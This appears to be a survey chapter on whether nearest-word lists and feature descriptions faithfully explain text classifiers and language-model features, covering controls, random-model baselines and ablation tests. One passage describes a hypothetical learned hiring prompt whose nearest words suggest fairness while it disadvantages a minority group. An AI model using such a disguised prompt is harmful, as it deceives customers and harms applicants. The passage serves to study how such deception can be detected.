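A nearest-word lookup divides the space of vectors into regions, and all vectors in a region have the same nearest word. Suppose the word closest to "question" is at distance d. Any vector within d/2 of "question" is at least d/2 from every other word, so "question" is its nearest word. Khashabi and colleagues used this argument to prove that infinitely many vectors share each nearest word.

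The proof requires a true distance, but the experiments used the dot product, which isn't one. With dot products, some words may have no region. If three words are at (3, 0), (1, 0) and (−3, 0), the word at (1, 0) never has the highest dot product, except in a tie. Any region that does exist is unlimited, since lengthening a vector doesn't change which word has the highest dot product with it. The high overlaps in the table show that most words in the target texts had enough room.

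The model works with the exact numbers in the vector, not with its nearest word. Suppose "question" is at (2, 0) and every other word is at least 2 away from it. Then (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) both have "question" as their nearest word. A layer that multiplies the second number by 50 outputs 25 and −25 for these vectors, and 0 for "question". Later layers can treat these three values differently.

Khashabi and colleagues attribute the effect to depth, because a network with many layers can respond to its input in more complicated ways. Their comparison of model sizes fits this explanation but doesn't isolate depth, because the larger GPT-2 models also use vectors with more dimensions. Training therefore has more directions in which to move a vector without changing its nearest word.

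### What this means for class features

The experiment shows that a vector's nearest words don't always match its behaviour. It doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces misleading vectors, because these prompts started at the irrelevant text and training kept them near it.

Evidence from ordinary prompt tuning is mixed. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that the five words nearest to a learned prompt vector were closely related in meaning. Class labels were often among them, even when training began with random numbers or randomly chosen words. For a collection of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature or science, the nearest words often included "science", "technology" and "engineering". But the words made little sense when read in order. Khashabi and colleagues also describe the nearest words of ordinary prompts as seemingly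 irrelevant. Finding a label near a vector doesn't show that the vector acts like that label.

Deliberate deception is a more immediate concern. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a learned prompt for ranking job applicants. The words nearest to the prompt describe a fair assessment of qualifications, but the prompt disadvantages a minority group. A customer who relied on those words and tested the prompt only on a few applicants outside that group would miss the problem.

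RepSet leaves less room for such a mismatch, because it compares its hidden vectors with word vectors directly. We can write a hidden vector as u = w + δ, where w is the vector of its nearest word and δ is the difference between the two. For any word v in a document,

v · u = v · w + v · δ

The last term is at most ‖v‖ ‖δ‖ in absolute value, and replacing negative values with zero cannot widen the gap. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and a hidden vector has a cosine of 0.95 with "goal". The distance between them is 0.32, so their values with any word differ by at most 0.32. With a cosine of 0.5, the distance is 1, and the limit adds no information because values between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1.

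A hidden vector that is very close to "goal" must therefore respond to words much as "goal" would. But the published lists leave out the similarities and the output weights, so we can't tell from them whether the third premise holds for RepSet.

RepSet could still produce misleading word lists if someone placed its hidden vectors exactly on irrelevant words, kept them there and trained only the output weights. Such a model might do well, since the random sets of Wu and colleagues were enough to classify sports articles. Each hidden vector would respond exactly as its nearest word does, but readers would learn little from the list about what distinguishes the classes.

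### Comparing deep features with output words

Many text classifiers now use a language model with dozens of layers, and a class feature may belong to any of them. The model keeps one vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output table to get a score for every word or word piece that could come next. A vector from the middle of the model is neither a word vector nor a prediction, so looking it up among the input words violates the first premise.

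We can instead compare it with the output words:

scores = U · norm(f)

Here f is the feature's vector, U is the output table, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before using the table. Researchers call this calculation "projection to the vocabulary". The highest-scoring words are those the feature would raise most if the later layers left it unchanged. PRISM uses almost the same calculation, but its prototypes feed directly into the output table, whereas a feature from an earlier layer also affects what the later layers compute.

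In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how often the words nearest to a feature's vector form a coherent list. The sparse autoencoders they studied are networks that learn large dictionaries of features, and were trained on the internal vectors of three models from 2024. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds when it is active. Liu and Deng compared encoder vectors with input words and decoder vectors with output words.

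A list counted as coherent if its top ten words had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if the scores were concentrated on a few words. For the output words, Liu and Deng set each of the three thresholds at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The exact percentages depend on these thresholds, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when Liu and Deng moved them.

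About a quarter of the features in the two versions of Google's Gemma-2 had coherent output words (24.0% and 25.6%). The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Meta's Llama-3.1, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last. Llama-3.1 also had many coherent lists of input words in the first layers and hardly any after the first third of the layers. Gemma-2 uses the same table for input and output words, while Llama-3.1 has two separate tables, so an early feature there can match input words without matching any output words.

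A meaningful feature can fail the test. For example, a feature whose top words are "doctor", "infection" and "hospital" has a clear subject but could fail because the words are spelled differently. Even when a feature passes, its top words may not show what it does. One that passed had both "trusted" and "distrust" among its top words, which share a topic but are opposites, so the feature could promote either trust or its absence.

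Liu and Deng also removed features while the models were running. In each layer they tested, they paired each of 100 features that had coherent lists with a feature that had no coherent list but was active at the same position. Removing the feature with the coherent list changed the associated word's score more in 88% to 100% of the pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

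The lists thus reflect real effects on the output, at least in the texts that activated each feature most strongly. But Liu and Deng measured only the size of the change, not whether the score went up or down. The result is also partly true by construction, because a feature with a high projection onto a word directly adds to that word's score. The experiment mainly shows that later layers do not usually cancel this contribution.

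According to *From Input to Output* (2026), a feature's projected words in early layers often resemble the words that activate it, while in late layers they more closely match its real effect on the output. In the middle layers, neither the activating words nor the projected words reliably indicate that effect, so word lists for those features need the most checking.

### What activates a feature and what it changes

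The words that activate a feature can differ from those it promotes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mostly in sentences about competition in business and finance. When they strengthened it, the model wrote about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature supports phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A full description therefore has to draw on both the feature's inputs, for the business setting, and its outputs, for the link to war.

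They compared three ways to collect evidence about a feature, each time giving the results to another language model that wrote a short description:

- Activating examples are the texts in which the feature is most active.
- Vocabulary projection uses the 50 output words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- Token change uses the words whose scores change most when the feature is strengthened in 32 random pieces of text.

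Only token change intervenes in the model's calculation, so it also captures effects that pass through later layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well each description predicted what activates the feature and what the feature does. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the model continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers strengthened either the feature or one of two random features. Another language model then had to choose which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

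For features of Gemma-2's main internal vectors, descriptions based on activating examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. Activating examples did better on the input test, but a combination of the other two methods was only 3.5 percentage points behind. Combining all three methods gave the best results overall, but the resulting descriptions still passed the output test only about two thirds of the time for these features and at most half the time for features from another part of the network. Vocabulary projection was worse at predicting outputs for features in early layers.

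The team then compared descriptions from activating examples with descriptions from projection for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the projection gave a more general concept. For the remaining 13% they had no clear connection. So even when both methods describe a feature successfully, what activates it can be unrelated to what it promotes.

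The output words can still help to find activating inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had seemed inactive in a large collection of texts and tried up to 1,600 new texts on each, based on the word lists from vocabulary projection and token change. They activated 62% of the features of the main internal vectors, but only 9% of those from the other part of the network. In most successful cases, a single word or word piece from the lists was enough. With so many attempts per feature, some successes may be accidental.

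These methods need adjusting for classifiers that replace the table of output words with a table of class weights. Projecting a feature onto the original vocabulary shows which next words it would have promoted in the language model, but the classifier no longer predicts next words. We should instead strengthen the feature and observe how the class scores change. If a model classifies by producing a label such as "positive" as its next word, its class scores are among its scores for output words, so the original methods work unchanged.

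### Asking the model to describe a learned prompt

All of these word lists describe one vector at a time, although a learned prompt may work only as a whole. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT that makes the language model itself describe the prompt. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the learned prompt and save the internal vectors at one layer.
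2. Prepare a second input that lists descriptions of other tasks, such as identifying spam, followed by as many placeholders ("x x x") as the prompt has vectors.
3. Run the model on this input, but at a chosen layer replace the vectors of the placeholders with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text, so that it adds a description in the same style.

For prompts trained on film reviews, the result could be "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". For prompts trained on news, it could be a list of the four correct topics. *Self-explaining SAE features* describes a similar method for single features, in which the researchers ask a model what a vector means as if it were a word.

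Ramati and colleagues tested InSPEcT on Llama models from 2023 and 2024. The descriptions matched the tasks better when the prompts were more accurate and when they contained more vectors. In the 2025 version of the work, Ramati and colleagues also got correct labels when they left the second input empty, though in a less regular format, so the example tasks they had put in that input weren't the source of the correct labels.

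In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, some words are misleading clues to whether one sentence follows from the other. They found that when such a word appeared in a description of a prompt, the model tended to predict the associated class too often for texts containing that word. When the word was absent from the description, there was no such tendency on average. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a correct list of labels, but it is a correlation, and nobody changed the prompt to see whether the bias disappeared.

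Omissions from a description are harder to interpret. Some prompts for the five film ratings produced descriptions that mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that these prompts may not capture the full range of ratings. The prompts often confused neighbouring ratings, but they still correctly labelled 55.4% of the "great" reviews. The model can therefore regularly predict a class that the description omits.

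Ramati and colleagues also tried some of the descriptions as ordinary instructions. Accuracy fell from 90% to 75% for positive and negative reviews, from 96% to 62% for subjective and objective sentences, and from 95% to 8.4% for news. The news result is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics, probably because the model often failed to answer with a topic. The description only listed topics, with no instruction to choose one. A poor result in this test shows that a description cannot replace the prompt, but the description may still be correct.

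InSPEcT was much less reliable on new tasks when Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) tested it in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*. They created 5,500 small classification tasks, each with five related labels such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula". On the tasks reserved for testing, InSPEcT found none of the correct labels. Its results depend heavily on which two layers it connects, and the model they used, Llama-3.1, allows 1,024 combinations. They used the one combination that had worked best on a sample of training tasks, so a separate search for each task might have found some labels. But such a search requires comparing the descriptions with the correct answer, which is impossible if nobody knows what a prompt does.

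Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of the language model to translate learned prompts into descriptions. On the test tasks, the translator found 80% of the labels. They trained another translator on a wider range of tasks, including summarising and translating texts, and used its descriptions as instructions for new tasks. The model's answers scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.7 when it was given the original learned prompts. InSPEcT's descriptions kept about 13% of the prompts' performance and the translator's about 32%. Correct instructions written by people scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so even a perfect description would lose much of what the prompt does.

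Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that the translator was trained to describe each prompt's task, not how the prompt solves it. If one prompt recognised positive reviews by their overall meaning and another by the word "excellent", the translator would learn to describe both in the same way. It can also produce a fluent description that is completely wrong. For a prompt trained to rate films from "terrible" to "great", it described a task of sorting sentences into invitations, requests to share a tweet, and other information.

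## Why a sensible word list is weak evidence

Kongsomjit and colleagues knew what the film-rating prompt did, so they could see that their translator had described it wrongly. Readers of a word list usually know only the name of the class. They tend to conclude that the explanation is right because the words fit the class.

A sensible word list is strong evidence for an explanation only if wrong explanations rarely come with one. Suppose half of all class features work as their word lists suggest, and 90% of these have sensible lists. If only 5% of the other features have sensible lists, seeing one raises the probability that the explanation is right from 50% to about 95%. If 85% of the other features have sensible lists, the probability rises only to about 51%. We need controls to estimate how often wrong explanations come with sensible lists.

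### Other causes of fitting words

Pre-trained word vectors group words by topic before a classifier is trained on any labelled text. A feature vector close to one cricket term will probably be close to others, whatever the feature does in the model. If two words each have a cosine of c with a feature, and c is positive, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1, which is 0.62 for c = 0.9. Words very close to the same vector therefore have to resemble one another, so ten words that fit the class are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

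A dataset with a single theme, such as the BBC sports articles, has a similar effect, because almost any word on the theme seems to fit.

Researchers can also report only the most sensible lists. If a meaningless feature has a 10% chance of getting a sensible list, a model with 50 such features will have five sensible lists on average.

Finally, readers can supply the connection between the words and the class themselves. "Drive", "cut" and "pull" look right under the heading "cricket" because they name cricket strokes, but golfers use all three words as well.

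### Controls that separate these causes

Each of the following controls removes something that a correct explanation needs, or shows something that a selective one hides.

| Control | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|
| Look up random vectors with the same average and spread as the word vectors | Their lists look about as sensible as those of the trained features |
| Keep the class features at their random starting values and train the rest of the model | The model classifies about as well as before |
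| Shuffle the class labels before training | The lists fit the classes about as well as before |
| Show the lists of all features | Most lists fit no class, or fit a class that the feature counts against |
| Train again with new random seeds | The predictions stay almost the same, but the lists change |

We can use random vectors to test the influence of the vocabulary and shuffled labels to test that of the articles. For RepSet, we could hide the class names, ask readers which class each list suggests, and count how often they choose the class with the highest output weight. We would then repeat this for many models trained on shuffled labels.

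*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for such comparisons. With B control models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 99 shuffled models score at least as high as the real model, p is 0.08, which is weak evidence for the real model's lists. With 20 shuffled models, p can't be lower than 0.048. Even a very low p-value would show only that the lists depend on the labels, not that the listed words change any predictions.

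The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar problem with BERT, a language model from 2018. Simple classifiers trained on the average internal vector at each layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing. But their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable, at every layer, from that of classifiers trained on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT. A random network still treats different words differently, so its average vector carries information about which words a review contains.

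Another experiment in the paper measured how much of the structure was already in the word vectors. It used a small version of the language model Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the input vectors alone scored about 0.45, and they still scored about 0.38 after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. The model had therefore learned something about geography in its layers, but comparing it only with guessing the average would have greatly exaggerated how much.

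### Sensible labels from untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
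- the same, but with the trained input and output word vectors left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of each word every time the word occurred

In the last version, no word has a consistent vector, so a feature cannot learn to recognise a particular word. Heap and colleagues expected explanations from this version to score no better than guessing.

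The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, read texts that activated each feature and wrote an explanation of it. They then marked words in other examples, sometimes the words that activated the feature and sometimes different ones. Using only the explanation, the language model had to identify the examples with the correct words marked. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

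For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent word vectors stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text and when they varied the autoencoders' size.

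The average score did not show how the features of random and trained models differed. Features from random models mostly responded to a single word or word piece, which makes them easy to explain. One responded to "lat" in "latimes", "superlative" and "Dovlatov". In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of words, and some of these features still had accurate explanations.

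Some explanations also show how a reader can invent a shared meaning. One feature of a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". These examples share only a string of letters, but the language model described the feature as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something.

Why do random networks have readable features at all? Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the few properties that are present, such as the identity of a word, and D turns them into a vector. A layer that multiplies x by a random table W produces

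Wx = (WD)z

The same few properties are still present but are represented by different vectors, so an autoencoder may be able to find them again. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can strengthen this structure, but they did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

These explanations came from texts that activated the features, not from their nearest words, so the study doesn't directly test the nearest-word method. It shows that even a feature with an accurate, readable description may not come from anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that features of trained models are meaningless.

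In other studies, random models have clearly failed as sources of readable features. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which explanation scores separated trained from random models well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features among the raw dimensions of language models, without an autoencoder. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of the 175 features tested reached the required score of 0.75. In an untrained Mistral 7B, 11 did. A separate unsupervised search found only one feature across the three random models, and its words were "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The paper used a different method from Heap and colleagues and only one random seed per model, so it doesn't overturn their result. It does suggest that a comparison with random models can be informative if the criterion is stricter,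 such as requiring a feature's words to share a meaning.

### Features held near their starting values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one control, every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features, then used each description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Its predictions were right 88% of the time for the restricted features and 90% for the fully trained ones.

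This result is less damaging than it sounds, because training can still change a vector a great deal within that limit. A vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction perpendicular to the starting one. That is a very strong match in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of only about 0.02. The encoder could also change during training.

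A stricter control fixed each feature's encoder vector in a random direction and trained only its activation threshold and decoder vector. About 30% of these features still had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues also picked the single feature that best indicated a given concept, such as a sentiment or a profession. In one comparison, a classifier using only that feature was 65% accurate with the random encoder and 70% accurate with the fully trained autoencoder, compared with 50% for guessing. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

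The random encoder was much worse at reconstructing the model's internal vectors. In one type of autoencoder, it accounted for 60% of their variation, compared with 85% after full training. Training therefore improved reconstruction, the autoencoder's main task, even though it made less difference to some measures of readability. The same could be true of a text classifier, so a test with fixed features should report both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its word lists.

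### Training again with a new seed

Training usually begins with random numbers, so each word list is just one of those the same procedure could have produced. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured how much such lists vary. They defined a word's stability as the average overlap between its ten nearest neighbours in different sets of word vectors.

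Three word2vec training runs on the same arts articles from the *New York Times* produced different lists of the ten words nearest to "international". Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists. The first also included "egyptian" and "folk", the second "ballet" and "whitney", and the third "ballet" and "jazz". On average, two runs shared four of the ten words, which is a stability of 40%. Any of the three lists would look reasonable to someone who knew that the articles were about the arts.

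Stability averaged 30% for nouns and 47% for numerals across many combinations of corpora and training methods. Neighbours matched more often when both sets of vectors came from the same kind of text, and GloVe was more stable than word2vec. Most of the corpora had only about 14,000 to 122,000 sentences, so large public collections of vectors may be more stable.

RepSet avoids this source of variation by using one fixed public collection of word vectors, but its hidden vectors still start from random values. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that simple sentiment classifiers differ even when they use the same word vectors. Changing the order of the training examples altered the classifiers about as much as switching to word vectors trained on different data. Changing the random starting values often had less effect.

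A word list can recur without being faithful. Sports words could recur in every RepSet model trained on the sports articles, even with shuffled labels. It is therefore best to check both whether the lists recur with the real labels and whether they lose their connection to the classes when the labels are shuffled.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) re-examined the problem that Heap and colleagues had found. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if its cosine similarity with some feature in that run was at least 0.7. About half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth recurred in at most 5%.

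Some features of autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 still had accurate descriptions, but the share of recurring features was much smaller than in the trained model. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, while the description scores did not. In the trained model, removing recurring features also damaged next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many non-recurring ones.

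The descriptions did contain some clues about which features recur. Descriptions of non-recurring features mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for recurring ones. GPT-5, given only the descriptions, sorted features into the two groups with 88% accuracy. A reader might reasonably be more suspicious of a list whose words have only spelling in common.

A feature that doesn't recur across runs may still reflect something real. One run might learn a vector for "wicket" and another for "umpire", while a second run learns their sum and difference. Both pairs span the same plane, but their word lists differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the non-recurring features of different runs lie in largely the same region of the space. In such cases we should explain the region as a whole, because the individual lists depend on how each run divided it.

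### What readers can judge

A word-intrusion test gives readers a task with a right answer instead of asking them whether a list looks sensible. Researchers have used it for topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. A reader might see five words from a list and one from elsewhere, in random order, and try to pick out the one that doesn't belong. The chance of guessing correctly is one in six, so about three of 20 readers would find it by chance. If 15 find it, the five words have something in common.

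The choice of intruder determines what the test measures. "Senator" is easy to spot among cricket words, but it would also be easy to spot among general sports words, so "goalkeeper" is a better intruder for testing whether the list is specific to cricket. With either intruder, the test measures only whether the words belong together.

People can pass the test and still misread the list. They may assume that cricket words next to the label "cricket" raise that class's score, or that the first word affects it most.

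In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) evaluated every feature instead of a chosen few. They trained small language models on the 2,000 most common words of a Wikipedia collection. Each word vector had 256 non-negative numbers, each treated as a feature. For each feature, they gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, the ten words with the highest values and asked whether all ten shared a category.

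In ordinary training with non-negative vectors, none of the 256 features passed in any of five runs. When Gaukstad and colleagues added a training term that rewards features for responding to words that lie close together, an average of 88 passed. These included features for years, family relationships and units of measurement. Reporting the whole count is much more informative than showing a few good lists, because readers also learn that about two thirds of the features failed.

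The added term barely changed the models' performance. Two models can therefore perform about equally well even when a third of the features are readable in one and none are readable in the other. So we can't infer from readable lists alone that a model works better or relies more on the listed words.

### Labels that fail in other wordings and languages

A feature's description can fit the texts it was based on but fail on others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this on features of Gemma-3-27B, using labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Serbian is useful for such a test because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert between them without changing the words.

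Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, plus reworded versions checked by native speakers. The study selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, and whose labels described a subject rather than a spelling or a language. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it was not.

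| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

Rewording an English sentence made 7% to 15% of the expected activations disappear. Failures were more common in Serbian, and at layer 53 they were about four times as frequent as in reworded English. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to three of the four versions of a sentence about a visually impaired skier, but not to the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

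Serbian differs from the other two languages partly because Karne chose features that had already responded to the same content in English and Russian. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. At layer 53, features failed to respond to the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as to the Latin one, although the words were identical. Karne suggests that the model's training data included less Serbian Cyrillic.

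The test examined only the features active at the last position of each sentence, and a more general feature may have activated in place of the expected one. The model as a whole may therefore have represented the meaning of more of these sentences than the table suggests. But someone using the "Olympic athletes" feature to find texts about athletes would miss some, and could not tell this from the label. Karne proposes writing labels from examples in several languages and flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts.

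## Tests of whether the listed words drive the class

A feature can respond to every text about athletes and still have no effect on which class a model chooses. To show that the listed words drive a class, we have to change those words in a text and measure how the class score changes. The quickest way to do this takes seconds. In the most demanding test, someone who has only the list tries to predict what the model will do with new texts.

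### Scoring one word at a time

The simplest test gives the model a document that consists of a single word. For RepSet we can write down the result exactly. A single word can pair with only one vector in each hidden set, and the best choice is the vector that gives the highest value, so the score of class c is

b(c) + Σₖ W(c, k) · maxⱼ ReLU(v · uₖⱼ)

where uₖⱼ is vector j of hidden set k. An empty document has the score b(c), so the rest is the word's own contribution. ApproxRepSet gives the same result, because in a document shorter than the hidden set each word pairs only with its best vector.

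Suppose a model has two hidden sets and no biases. Set A contains (1, 0) and (1, 1), with output weights of 0.5 for football and −0.1 for cricket. Set B contains (0, 1) and (1, 3), with output weights of −0.3 for football and 0.2 for cricket.

| Word | Best cosine, set A | Best cosine, set B | Value, set A | Value, set B | Football score | Cricket score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.32 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
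| striker (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| wicket (−1, 2) | 0.32 | 0.89 | 1 | 5 | −1.0 | 0.9 |

A nearest-word lookup returns "goal" and "striker" for set A, and the output weights show that set A favours football. But the model assigns a document containing only "striker" to cricket, because the word has a higher value with set B than with set A. Someone who saw only set A's word list and output weights would wrongly predict football for this document.

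Scoring every word in the BBC sports articles with the RepSet model that produced the published lists takes about 13 million dot products, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. We can then rank the words by the difference between their score for a class and their score for the closest competing class.

One-word scores can still mislead, because a word's effect in a real article depends on which other words are matched to the hidden vectors. Suppose an article already contains "wicket" and "innings", and "innings" is at (−2, 4). Matching these two words to the two vectors in set B gives a higher value than any matching that includes "striker", so adding "striker" leaves set B's matching value at 12. It raises set A's matching value from 2 to 5. The football score therefore rises by 1.5 and the cricket score falls by 0.3, the opposite of what one would expect from the one-word scores.

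The test also doesn't measure how often a word occurs. It is less reliable for networks that read words in order, since a network trained on whole sentences may give odd outputs for a one-word text.

### Feeding the listed words back

Another test gives the model all the words of an explanation at once and checks whether it chooses the same class as before. *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies this test to two networks similar to those of Arras and colleagues but with several layers. One sorted one-sentence film reviews into positive and negative with 80.0% accuracy, and the other sorted news items into four topics with 92.1% accuracy.

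Their explanations come from a nearest-word lookup, but the vector they look up is not one that the network learned. They construct it separately for each text:

1. Run the network on the text. For each position in the first layer, take the dot product of its activations with the gradient of the predicted class's score, which estimates how much the position contributes to the score. Keep the three highest positions.
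2. For each of these positions, start from random vectors in place of words and adjust them until they excite the position in the same way as the real text did.
3. Average the adjusted vectors and find the words with the highest cosine similarity to the average.

Each position in the first layer covers five consecutive words, so the second step adjusts five vectors. It maximises

a · a′ − λ₁‖X‖² + λ₂ Sim(X)

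where a is the list of activations at the position for the real text, a′ is the same list for the artificial input, and X is the set of five vectors. The λ₁ term stops the vectors from growing without limit. Sim(X) is high when the five vectors resemble one another, so that their average is a reasonable summary of them.

For a news item about an American football player, the words included "Olympics", "TOURNAMENT" and "Newcastle", but also "GLOOM", "whiner" and "hushed". Yuan and colleagues then combined the five nearest words for each of the three positions into a new 15-word text and ran the same network on it. The network assigned the new text the same class as the original for 93.4% of the film reviews and 84.3% of the news items.

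The paper does not report how often other words would have produced a match. If someone picked 15 words without looking at the text, we would expect a match about half the time with two equally common classes and a quarter of the time with four. The news test set has 1,900 items per topic, so 25% is a good estimate there. On a scale where such guessing scores 0 and perfect matching scores 1, the results are about 0.87 for the reviews and 0.79 for the news, so the explanations clearly carry information about the class.

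A stricter control would use words related to the text but not selected by the method. Three five-word stretches can cover most of a one-sentence review, and the words nearest to any large part of a positive review may well be positive. We could repeat the test with three random positions, or with the three that contribute least. If the words nearest to those positions also matched the class 90% of the time, the first step of the method would have added almost nothing.

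A match also doesn't show that each word matters. If "Olympics" and "TOURNAMENT" are enough for the network to predict sport, it will do so whatever the other 13 words are. To test each word in a class's list, we could draw many small groups of words from the list and record how the class score changes when that word is added or removed.

### Removing words from real texts

The tests so far use artificial texts. To find out what a word does in a real text, we can delete it and run the model again. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) describes the basic version, called leave-one-out. A word's importance is the model's probability for its chosen class with the word, minus its probability for that class without the word.

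Leave-one-out underestimates words that have substitutes, like "rocket" in the earlier example with "orbit", so we also need to remove groups of words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of data and scores for testing explanations, define two measures for a group of words r in a text x:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model gives its chosen class a probability of 0.90 for a cricket article. The probability of that class falls to 0.40 if we delete the listed cricket words, and to 0.85 if we keep only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because the words alone preserve the prediction.

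DeYoung and colleagues applied these measures to methods that score the words of a single text. Attention uses the weights a network assigns when it averages its internal vectors. The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a word's vector. LIME repeatedly removes random groups of words and fits a linear model to the results. The table shows the average comprehensiveness after removing the highest-ranked 1% to 50% of the words.

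| Ranking of the words | Film reviews | Fact-checking | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.081 |

Removing words at random also lowers the probability, so the scores should be compared with the last row. In the fact-checking data, attention did barely better than a random order.

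To test a word list for a class, we would set r to the words in the text that appear on the list. We should also report how many texts contain any listed words, since the test doesn't apply to the others. With the rare cricket words of Jiang and colleagues, the test would exclude most of the sports articles.

We can also add listed words to texts from other classes. If "wicket" drives cricket predictions, adding it to a football article should raise the cricket score relative to the football score. This test avoids the problem of substitutes, because a football article seldom contains other cricket words that already have the same effect.

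### The objection that edited texts are unnatural

Deleting words produces texts unlike any in the training data. A model's confidence may fall because the deletion removed evidence for the class, or because the text is now unusual. Wallace and colleagues add that networks can assign very high confidence to meaningless snippets, so confidence is a poor guide to whether the evidence is still there.

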